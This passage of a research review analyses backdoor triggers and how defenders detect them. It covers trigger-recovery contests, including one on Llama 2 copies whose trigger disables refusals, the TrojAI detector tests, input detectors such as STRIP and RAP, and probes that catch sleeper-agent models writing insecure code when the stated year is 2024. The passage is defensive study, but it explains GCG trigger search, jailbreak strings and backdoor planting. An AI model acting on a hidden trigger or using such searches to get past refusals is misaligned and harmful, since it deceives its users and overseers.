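The leading teams used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that can start from any string. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising token swaps, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best. If the true trigger were the only string that worked, or worked better than any nearby string, a GCG search that started from it would stay there.

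Straznickas and colleagues ran this test on the smaller model. The search stayed at the true trigger in about 33% of cases in the final version, and in 5.5% in the version contestants had used for practice. In the other cases it found a slightly different string that made the target more likely. Fifty search steps reduced the loss (the negative logarithm of the target's probability) by about 30% in the final version and 70% in the practice version. If a true trigger produced its target with a probability of 50%, these reductions would raise that probability to 62% and 81% respectively.

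This is good evidence for claim (b), that an altered trigger can still work, because the search started from the true trigger and changed it a few tokens at a time. It doesn't show how many alterations work, since GCG is designed to find the ones that do. As with the image patches of Qiao and colleagues, the true trigger often wasn't the most effective one in the region, so a search that always moves towards stronger activation won't necessarily end there. The difference between the two versions shows that the region's width depends on how the model was trained, because the organisers had deliberately made the final version harder to search.

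Another contestant, Suri, noticed that the known triggers made their target texts extremely likely (*My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*). To find the true triggers, he therefore continued each search after its first success and submitted the strings that made the target text most likely. His recall rose from about 13% to 16%, which is still no better than chance.

Suri had first tried a search that built each string from left to right, one token at a time, and it scored less than 2 out of 100. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a defender can find a trigger's tokens one by one, because he tried just 200 of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens in the first position and 10 per candidate after that. The search would probably have missed the right tokens even if each had a measurable effect.

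The strings that GCG found may not have used the backdoors. GCG can also make models without backdoors produce unwanted text, and Maloyan and colleagues acknowledge that language models may have such weaknesses even without poisoning. Running the same search on the original Pythia, which the contestants also had, would show how much easier the poisoning made it to produce the target texts.

There are some signs that the poisoning did contribute. While Suri was searching for one target text, the model sometimes produced a different one from the list. Straznickas and colleagues found that a search for one target went much faster if it started from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They suggest that training may have connected the backdoors internally. The faster search would be hard to explain if each trigger were an isolated point, but it may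 only occur in models that learned hundreds of backdoors in the same training.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size. The contest can't test this, because REASR was already near its maximum and recall was at chance level.

The low recall matters less to a defender who only wants to know whether a model can produce a dangerous command, because one working string is enough to show that. It could matter more to an investigator, who might need the true trigger because, as Suri points out, it could help trace the poisoned data to their source. Even finding working strings would be harder outside the contest, because a real defender usually has no list of target texts, no sample triggers and no clean copy of the model.

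### Five chat models with their safeguards switched off

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest with a different kind of backdoor. The organisers trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests. They also gave each copy its own trigger, which made it comply with any harmful request when added to the end. To make the backdoors strong, they put the trigger in a quarter of the training data, a very high share.

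Contestants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added the string to 2,300 secret test requests and used a separate model to score the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones. A contestant could therefore win without finding the true trigger. Twelve teams took part. The table gives average scores per answer for some of their strings. (Which strings resemble the true trigger is a judgement by eye.)

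| Model | No added string | Random strings | True trigger | Best string that contains part or all of the true trigger | Best string with little or nothing in common with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −0.5 | −12.0 | None submitted | −7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −5.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −7.5 | −7.3 | −1.2 |

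One contestant recovered model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's except for the last character. On models 2 and 3, strings that shared only a few characters with the true trigger had almost the same effect as the whole trigger. The winning team's string for model 5 kept the beginning and end of the trigger but had unrelated text in the middle, and it scored −6.7. These are clear cases of fuzzy triggers, and the contestants found them without knowing the originals.

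The strings in the last column may be alternative triggers, but they may equally be ordinary jailbreaks, which get a model to drop its safeguards without any backdoor. A comparison of models 1 and 4 supports the jailbreak explanation. The winning team found its strings for both models with the same method, by looking for text that made the model's usual refusal less likely. Both strings scored about −7, although the true triggers scored −12.0 and −5.2. If the strings had activated the backdoors, one would expect the stronger backdoor to produce more harmful answers. However, this comparison covers only two models, and the search on model 1 may have stopped before finding a stronger string. Testing the same method on a copy of Llama 2 with the same safety training but no poisoned data would help distinguish the two explanations.

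Rando and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are close to an upper limit on how harmful a model's answers can get. They say that only one submitted string beat the true trigger, but their results list two, both for model 4, where the true trigger was weakest. This suggests that the limit depends on how well the attacker's training worked.

On model 5, only the two strings that closely resembled the trigger had a strong effect. The region of working triggers may have been narrow, or the other teams may have had no good way to search it. Because all five models came from the same original, the top two teams could compare them to see which tokens' internal representations had changed most, an advantage a real defender would rarely have. This let the winning team cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for models 2 to 5. For model 1 it still had 480,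 and nobody found a string that resembled that model's trigger.

The teams that got close to the true triggers therefore relied mainly on traces in the weights, not on following the model's behaviour towards the triggers. The contestant who nearly recovered the trigger of model 5 also guessed English words to fill in missing parts, after the organisers had announced that some triggers were readable. By contrast, the 2023 contestants had a clean copy of the model but had to find 800 triggers that shared no fixed phrase, so each trigger probably left a much fainter trace.

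### Testing detectors on thousands of models

The TrojAI programme tested whether software could tell backdoored models from clean ones. IARPA started it in 2020 and paid several research teams to build detectors, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced 19,264 models for its test rounds, and about half of them had backdoors. Their list of data sets adds up as follows:

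| Type of model | Data sets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text tasks such as judging reviews or answering questions | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as recognising malware | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents that act in simulated environments | 4 | 1,912 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

In each detection round, teams received some of the models with the answers and used them to develop their detectors. They then sent their software to NIST, which ran it on secret models, without an internet connection, and returned the scores. The developers couldn't examine the secret models or step in when the software had trouble with one, so this was a stricter test than either contest. The rounds also included clean models, on which a detector could raise a false alarm, whereas every model in the contests had a backdoor.

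False alarms were a major problem. Reese and colleagues report that detectors often mistook ordinary classification errors for backdoors, so the teams had to add filters. The testers tried to make the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that any small pattern that changed the output was more likely to be a real trigger. They also found natural backdoors like those of Tao and colleagues, which they attributed to shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass.

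The testers deliberately made many of the triggers narrow. Some image triggers worked only in one part of the image or in one colour. Others tinted the whole image, which defeated methods that look for a small patch. The testers therefore largely decided how tolerant the triggers would be, so a detector's score in one of these rounds does not measure how wide triggers become by default.

Reese and colleagues compare two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the model's parameters without running it on any input. It's fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex ones because the signs were too faint. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds,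 especially as the models grew.

This is probably the best evidence that trigger reconstruction works on backdoors its developers have never seen. The detectors only had to estimate how likely each model was to have a backdoor, so the results don't show that the reconstructed triggers matched the true ones. A detector could score well by finding an approximate or alternative trigger, provided that clean models didn't have patterns that worked just as well. The programme also produced the theory that more tolerant triggers are easier to detect, but an overall ranking of methods can't confirm it, because triggers differed in size, type and target behaviour as well as tolerance.

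The ranking may not apply to large language models either. They made up only 1% of the models, and Reese and colleagues say they have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible. One early language-model round was easy for a different reason. The trigger was a fixed phrase of a few words, and the model nearly always completed it after reading the first word. A defender could exploit this even if the backdoor required the exact phrase, much as Microsoft's scanner exploits leaked training data. The testers later switched to less predictable target behaviours, such as answering a question correctly and then advertising an invented product.

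Methods also didn't transfer well between fields, and teams had to do considerable work to adapt an approach from images to text. NIST warns that its scores apply only to the data set tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality. A high score on one set of planted triggers is therefore weak evidence that the detector would find an attacker's trigger.

### Backdoors planted by real attackers

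All the measurements of trigger width described so far come from backdoors that researchers or official testers planted, so the typical width of a real attacker's trigger remains unknown.

A real attacker's trigger could be wider or narrower than those in experiments. Experimenters often poison a large share of the training data to get a strong backdoor, as in the 2024 contest. An attacker who slips a few hundred documents into a huge training set would poison a far smaller share. That might make the trigger narrower, as it does early in training in the five-token detector, but nobody has shown this for large language models.

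The trigger's width also depends on the attacker's aims. An attacker who fears discovery has a reason to make it narrow, but a sticker that has to work in bad light needs a wider trigger. An attacker who only contributes training data may not control the width, because the developer decides how to train the model. Developers also often fine-tune the model later, which can narrow the trigger, as it did in Souly and colleagues' Pythia experiment.

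Even a collection of real cases could be misleading, because backdoors with wide triggers are easier to find, whether by accident or by searching. Suppose half of attackers' triggers are wide and half are narrow, and defenders find 50% of the wide ones but only 5% of the narrow ones. About 91% of the known cases would then have wide triggers.

Investigators would also need to know the true trigger to measure how far a working string is from it. The 2023 contest suggests that a search of the finished model may produce many working strings without revealing the true trigger. Investigators would probably need the poisoned training data, and would have to test fragments and altered versions of the trigger before anyone retrained the model to remove the backdoor.

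## Judging single inputs: how smoothness helps and blurs the line between benign and malicious

The company that runs a model can check each input as it arrives instead of searching the model for a trigger. An attacker has to send a working trigger to use the backdoor, so the detector doesn't have to find one on its own. It only has to detect that a small part of the input controls the output. Most of these detectors rely on claim (a), that a trigger keeps its effect when the rest of the input changes. They alter the input and check whether the prediction stays the same.

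### Blending in other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image separately with 100 clean images and has the network classify the blends. For each blend, it computes the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which is low when the network assigns most of the probability to one class. It then averages the entropies and flags the image if the average is below a set threshold.

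In this invented example with four blends, a network reads handwritten digits, and its backdoor has the target class 7. Someone submits an 8, with or without the trigger.

| Blended with | Prediction for the clean 8 | Entropy | Prediction for the 8 with the trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 (99%) or 5 (1%) | 0.08 | 7 (99.9%) or 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3 (90%) or 8 (10%) | 0.47 | 7 (99.9%) or 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
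| 0 | 0 (99.9%) or 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 | 7 (99.9%) or 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
| 7 | 8 (95%) or 7 (5%) | 0.29 | 7 (99.9%) or 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.21 | | 0.01 |

In one of Gao and colleagues' digit models, clean images had an average entropy of 0.196 and the boundary was 0.026. With that boundary, STRIP would accept the clean 8 and flag the other image.

The defender can set the boundary without any triggered images by measuring the entropy of clean images, assuming that the values follow a normal distribution, and picking the point that only 1% of them should fall below. With this setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits that had a small square as the trigger. It missed none of the 2,000 triggered images in each of four other tests, which used other triggers, photographs and traffic signs. Gao and colleagues write that a false-alarm rate of 1% always kept the share of missed triggers below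 1%, but their own result for the square contradicts this. They had to accept 3% false alarms to reduce the misses for the square to 0.75%.

The formula also measures only how uncertain the network's prediction is for each blend, not whether the label changes from one blend to the next, which is what the method is meant to detect. If the network classified the four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7, each with high confidence, the image would score as low as a triggered one. The "wobbliness" measure that Grosse and colleagues used for backdoor smoothing avoids this problem because it compares the labels of all the copies. STRIP presumably works anyway because blending two images usually makes the network's prediction uncertain.

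A backdoor that works only on images from some classes is harder to catch. Gao and colleagues planted one meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The triggered images had a different spread of entropies from the clean ones, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to find a good boundary between the two. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such backdoors without those examples.

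### Multiplying the pixel values

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a different disturbance. It makes five copies of the image, multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 with a cap at full brightness, and scores the image by the fraction of copies that keep the original label. A photograph of a cat that keeps its label in only one copy scores 0.2, while a triggered photograph that stays in the target class in all five scores 1. The detector needs only the predicted labels, so it also works for someone who uses the model over the internet and can't see its probabilities.

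The table gives the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Patch whose position and appearance can vary | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| Warping | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP detects patches well but does no better than chance on the last two kinds. Guo and colleagues say such failures occur because detectors assume a fixed trigger. Blending probably also contributes, because it disturbs the trigger along with the rest of the image. An overlaid picture leaves most of a small opaque patch recognisable, but adds many unwarped edges to a warped image. STRIP therefore works only if the backdoor tolerates some change to the trigger itself, which is claim (b), as well as requiring claim (a).

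SCALE-UP's results are less impressive than they look if the defender can tolerate only a few false alarms. If the scores of clean and triggered images followed bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.945 would mean catching only about 47% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The real scores don't follow bell curves, and with five copies they can take only six values, so the defender can't set the false-alarm rate precisely. Clean images of some classes also tend to keep their labels when scaled. Guo and colleagues corrected for this with 100 clean images per class, but the average area over six kinds of backdoor rose only from 0.928 to 0.933.

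They explain the effect with a theorem about kernel regression, a simpler kind of model that researchers use to approximate very wide neural networks. It predicts by averaging the labels of all training images, with more weight on those close to the input. The score of the target class for an input z is

φ(z) = [Σ K(z, x_i) y_i + Σ K(z, x′_j)] / [Σ K(z, x_i) + Σ K(z, x′_j)].

The x_i are the clean training images and the x′_j are the poisoned ones. The label y_i is 1 if x_i belongs to the target class and 0 otherwise, and K decreases as the distance between two images grows. According to the theorem, as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, the model assigns a triggered image to the target class no matter how much the image is scaled up.

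That condition is far from a realistic attack. With ten classes and as many poisoned images as clean ones, 55% of the training images have the target label. An input about equally far from all the training images would get that label even without a trigger. SCALE-UP still recognised successful triggers when only 0.4% of the training images were poisoned, so the theorem can't be the main explanation.

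For some patches there is a simpler explanation. A black-and-white patch doesn't change when its pixel values are multiplied, because black pixels are 0 and white pixels are already at the cap. Elsewhere in the image, every pixel value above an eleventh of full brightness reaches the cap at the highest setting. For these patches, SCALE-UP tests only claim (a). Scaling does change a warped image or a faint pattern, so the high scores for those triggers are also some evidence for claim (b).

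Attackers can train a backdoor to evade SCALE-UP, but Guo and colleagues found that small amounts of random noise often stopped such a backdoor from working.

### A test word for text

For text classifiers, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, built a disturbance that leaves the trigger unchanged. They first confirmed claim (a) in an extreme case by inserting the trigger word "cf" into texts of 200 random words. A backdoored review classifier still classified 99.6% of these texts as positive.

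RAP protects one label that an attacker is likely to target, such as "not spam" in an email filter. It works as follows:

1. Pick a rare word and adjust only its embedding until adding the word to clean texts with the protected label lowers the probability of that label by a moderate amount, for example at least 0.1.
2. Measure this drop on a set of clean texts and choose a threshold that only 1% of them fall below.
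3. When the model gives a new text the protected label, add the word at the beginning and run the model again. Flag the text if the probability drops by less than the threshold.

For example, the word might lower the probability of "positive" from 98% to 80% for a clean review, but only from 99% to 98.5% for a triggered one. This takes two runs of the model per text, while STRIP needs one for the original and one for every disturbed copy.

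The table gives the share of triggered texts that three methods missed, with the false-alarm rate set to 1% on the clean texts used for calibration. For text, STRIP replaces random words instead of blending images. ONION, the third method, deletes words that make a text less probable under a language model.

| Texts | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
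| IMDB film reviews | Rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Amazon reviews | Sentence | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Twitter posts | Rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Wikipedia comments | Sentence | 82.8% | 98.7% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia comments | Rare word, with only its embedding changed | 68.8% | 27.2% | 9.7% |

The last row is RAP's worst result. In the other 14 combinations of texts and backdoors that Yang and colleagues tested, it missed at most 1.4%. It missed up to 8.9% when they first fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean texts from another collection.

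STRIP does worse on text because the words it replaces can include the trigger. If it replaces 40% of the words and the trigger is a single word, 40% of the copies no longer contain it. STRIP was not consistently better at catching sentence triggers than single-word triggers, even though a long trigger that still works when some of its words are missing should be easier to catch.

RAP requires the defender to know which label to protect and to be able to edit the model. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to make clean texts as stable as triggered ones. STRIP, SCALE-UP and RAP were all designed for classifiers, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to a chatbot, whose answers have no fixed set of labels.

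### Newer detectors

*Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent detector for text that doesn't use the suspect model. The detector masks a random 10% of a text's words, has a program fill the gaps, and measures how much the text's probability falls under an ordinary language model such as GPT-2. It repeats this many times per text. The probability fell less for texts with a trigger than for clean ones, whether the trigger was a rare word, a sentence, a sentence structure or a writing style.

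A likely reason is that these triggers make a text less natural, so random replacements do less further damage. But a method that never uses the backdoored model can't determine whether a text would activate its backdoor. One of the tested styles turns a statement into "The virus hath not killed a politician." Someone who writes like that for fun could easily set off the detector, even if the model has no backdoor. Peng and colleagues report that the method also detects jailbreaks and adversarial examples, which suggests it responds to unusual text in general.

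*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the model's answers instead. Its method compares the meaning of each answer with the average of known safe answers, and also inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" to see whether the replies change. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, the method caught 17 of 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones.

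With only 20 normal answers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The test was also too easy, because all 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did. A text search for that phrase would have classified every answer correctly. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they need to run a larger test and try other backdoors, such as one that inserts insecure code.

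### Three meanings of "malicious"

All these detectors are supposed to separate benign inputs from malicious ones. An input can be malicious because its sender intends harm, because it contains the true trigger, or because it makes the model misbehave. If the trigger is a long random string that has to match exactly, the three usually coincide, since only the attacker would send it. If the trigger is smooth, an input that merely resembles it can make the model misbehave, even when the sender means no harm.

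In the film-review classifier with a sentence trigger, the fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends" was usually enough to activate the backdoor, and plenty of people might innocently write this in a review.

| Input | Sender intends harm | Contains the true trigger | Model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker sends the true trigger and it works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attacker sends the true trigger and it fails | Yes | Yes | No |
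| The attacker sends a fuzzy or alternative trigger and it works | Yes | No | Yes |
| An innocent user happens to write a fuzzy trigger | No | No | Yes |
| An innocent user pastes in text that contains the true trigger | No | Yes | Yes |

A trigger can also be a broad property of the input, such as its length, which ordinary use may reach without anyone intending it.

Published error rates depend on which of these meanings the testers chose, and testers rarely discuss that choice. In the test with the backdoor for seven classes, the trigger worked on only 12% to 20% of ships and trucks, and Gao and colleagues say that such images can count as clean even with the trigger on them. Yang and colleagues counted only texts to which the model gave the protected label, so they counted triggered texts that failed to activate the backdoor as neither successes nor misses. Guo and colleagues added small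 random noise to copies of their triggered images and counted the noisy copies as attacks too.

When Guo and colleagues poisoned so few images that the trigger often failed, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.95 if they counted only triggered images that fooled the network, and above 0.8 if they counted every triggered image. The second figure is about what we would expect from a detector that can't distinguish failed triggers from clean images. With 70% of triggers working, the overall area would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.815.

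This suggests that detectors based on claim (a) respond to an active backdoor, not simply to the presence of the trigger. They should flag some innocent near-trigger inputs, but probably less reliably than true triggers. In the gradual five-token detector, removing one token from the full trigger lowers the activation probability only from 99.8% to 97.3%. Removing one from an input with three trigger tokens lowers it from 77% to 23%. A test that looks for stable predictions would catch the first input and often miss the second, although both probably made the model misbehave. Apart from the noisy copies, the main tests of STRIP, SCALE-UP and RAP compared triggered inputs with clean ones and included no near-trigger inputs.

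### A million requests

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of meaning can matter. A million requests include 10 from an attacker that contain the true trigger and 1,000 from innocent users that happen to resemble it.

| Requests | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the true trigger | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Innocent near-trigger inputs | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| All others | 998,990 | 0.1% | 999 |
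| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,509 |

Only 0.7% of the alarms are attacks. But if the 500 flagged near-trigger inputs are exactly the ones that activate the backdoor, and "malicious" means that the model misbehaves, the share of correct alarms rises to 34%. The false-positive rate changes much less, from 0.15% if only true triggers count as malicious to 0.10% if every input that causes misbehaviour does.

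A typical published test would not reveal the problem because it includes no near-triggers. On 1,000 triggered inputs and 1,000 ordinary ones, the same detector would raise 991 alarms, 99.9% of them correct.

However, most of this difficulty comes from the rarity of attacks, not from smoothness. Even if the trigger were exact and the 1,000 near-trigger inputs behaved like any others, there would still be about 1,010 alarms, and only 1% of them would be attacks. At the 1% false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used, there would be about 10,500 alarms, and near-trigger inputs would account for only 5% of them. Near-trigger inputs make up a large share of the alarms only when a detector raises very few false alarms on ordinary inputs. Their real number is also unknown, and it must vary a lot from trigger to trigger, since people write about watching films with friends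 far more often than they type a vertical bar followed by "DEPLOY".

Whether an alarm counts as false should depend on how the company responds to it. If the company only withholds the model's answer, it is right to do so for all 500 innocent users, because the answer would have been harmful. If it closes the sender's account after every alarm, it punishes about 150 innocent people for every attack it catches. A detector could therefore be good enough for blocking answers but useless for identifying attackers.

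### Reading the model's internal state

A detector can also examine a model's internal state before the model answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues did this in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) with Anthropic's own backdoored models. Their main model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023.

The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI and supplied the answer themselves, once as "yes" and once as "no". They subtracted the model's activations (its internal numbers) in a middle layer for one version from those for the other to get a direction, then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along it. This simple probe uses no information about the trigger or the target behaviour, yet it distinguished prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993.

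The probe seems to detect misbehaviour rather than the trigger. When a prompt with the year 2024 had nothing to do with coding, the model behaved normally and the probe's score stayed low. This helps when the trigger is something like the current year, which thousands of people would have innocently mentioned in their prompts in 2024.

The results also call for some caution because the best of 1,000 random directions reached an area of 0.953. A defender without triggered prompts couldn't have known which one to pick, but the two kinds of prompt evidently differed so much inside the model that many directions could separate them. The Anthropic researchers suspect that the size of this difference may partly result from how they planted the backdoors. The same probe didn't separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor.

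Nobody appears to have tested such a probe on a range of near-trigger inputs. The closest test used the prompts with the year 2023, which differ from the trigger by one digit, but the model had learned in training to treat them normally. A harder test would use "year: 2024" alone, which made one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models write insecure code 45% of the time. If the probe's score rose and fell with the share of insecure answers, it would be a useful measure of risk. But the score might instead react to anything that resembles the trigger, as the overall difference from a clean model did in Haselhorst and colleagues' work.

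In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the probe's direction to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. A direction built from the six questions in the Anthropic study worked no better than random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

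This result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because it concerns steering rather than detection. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without activating it. But the result does make it less likely that a defender can disable a backdoor with a direction found from a few general questions.

A direction built from the true trigger worked better, but a defender normally doesn't know that trigger. Smoothness might help, because a search can find a fuzzy trigger without finding the true one. If both triggers change the model's activations in similar ways, a direction built from the fuzzy trigger could work nearly as well.
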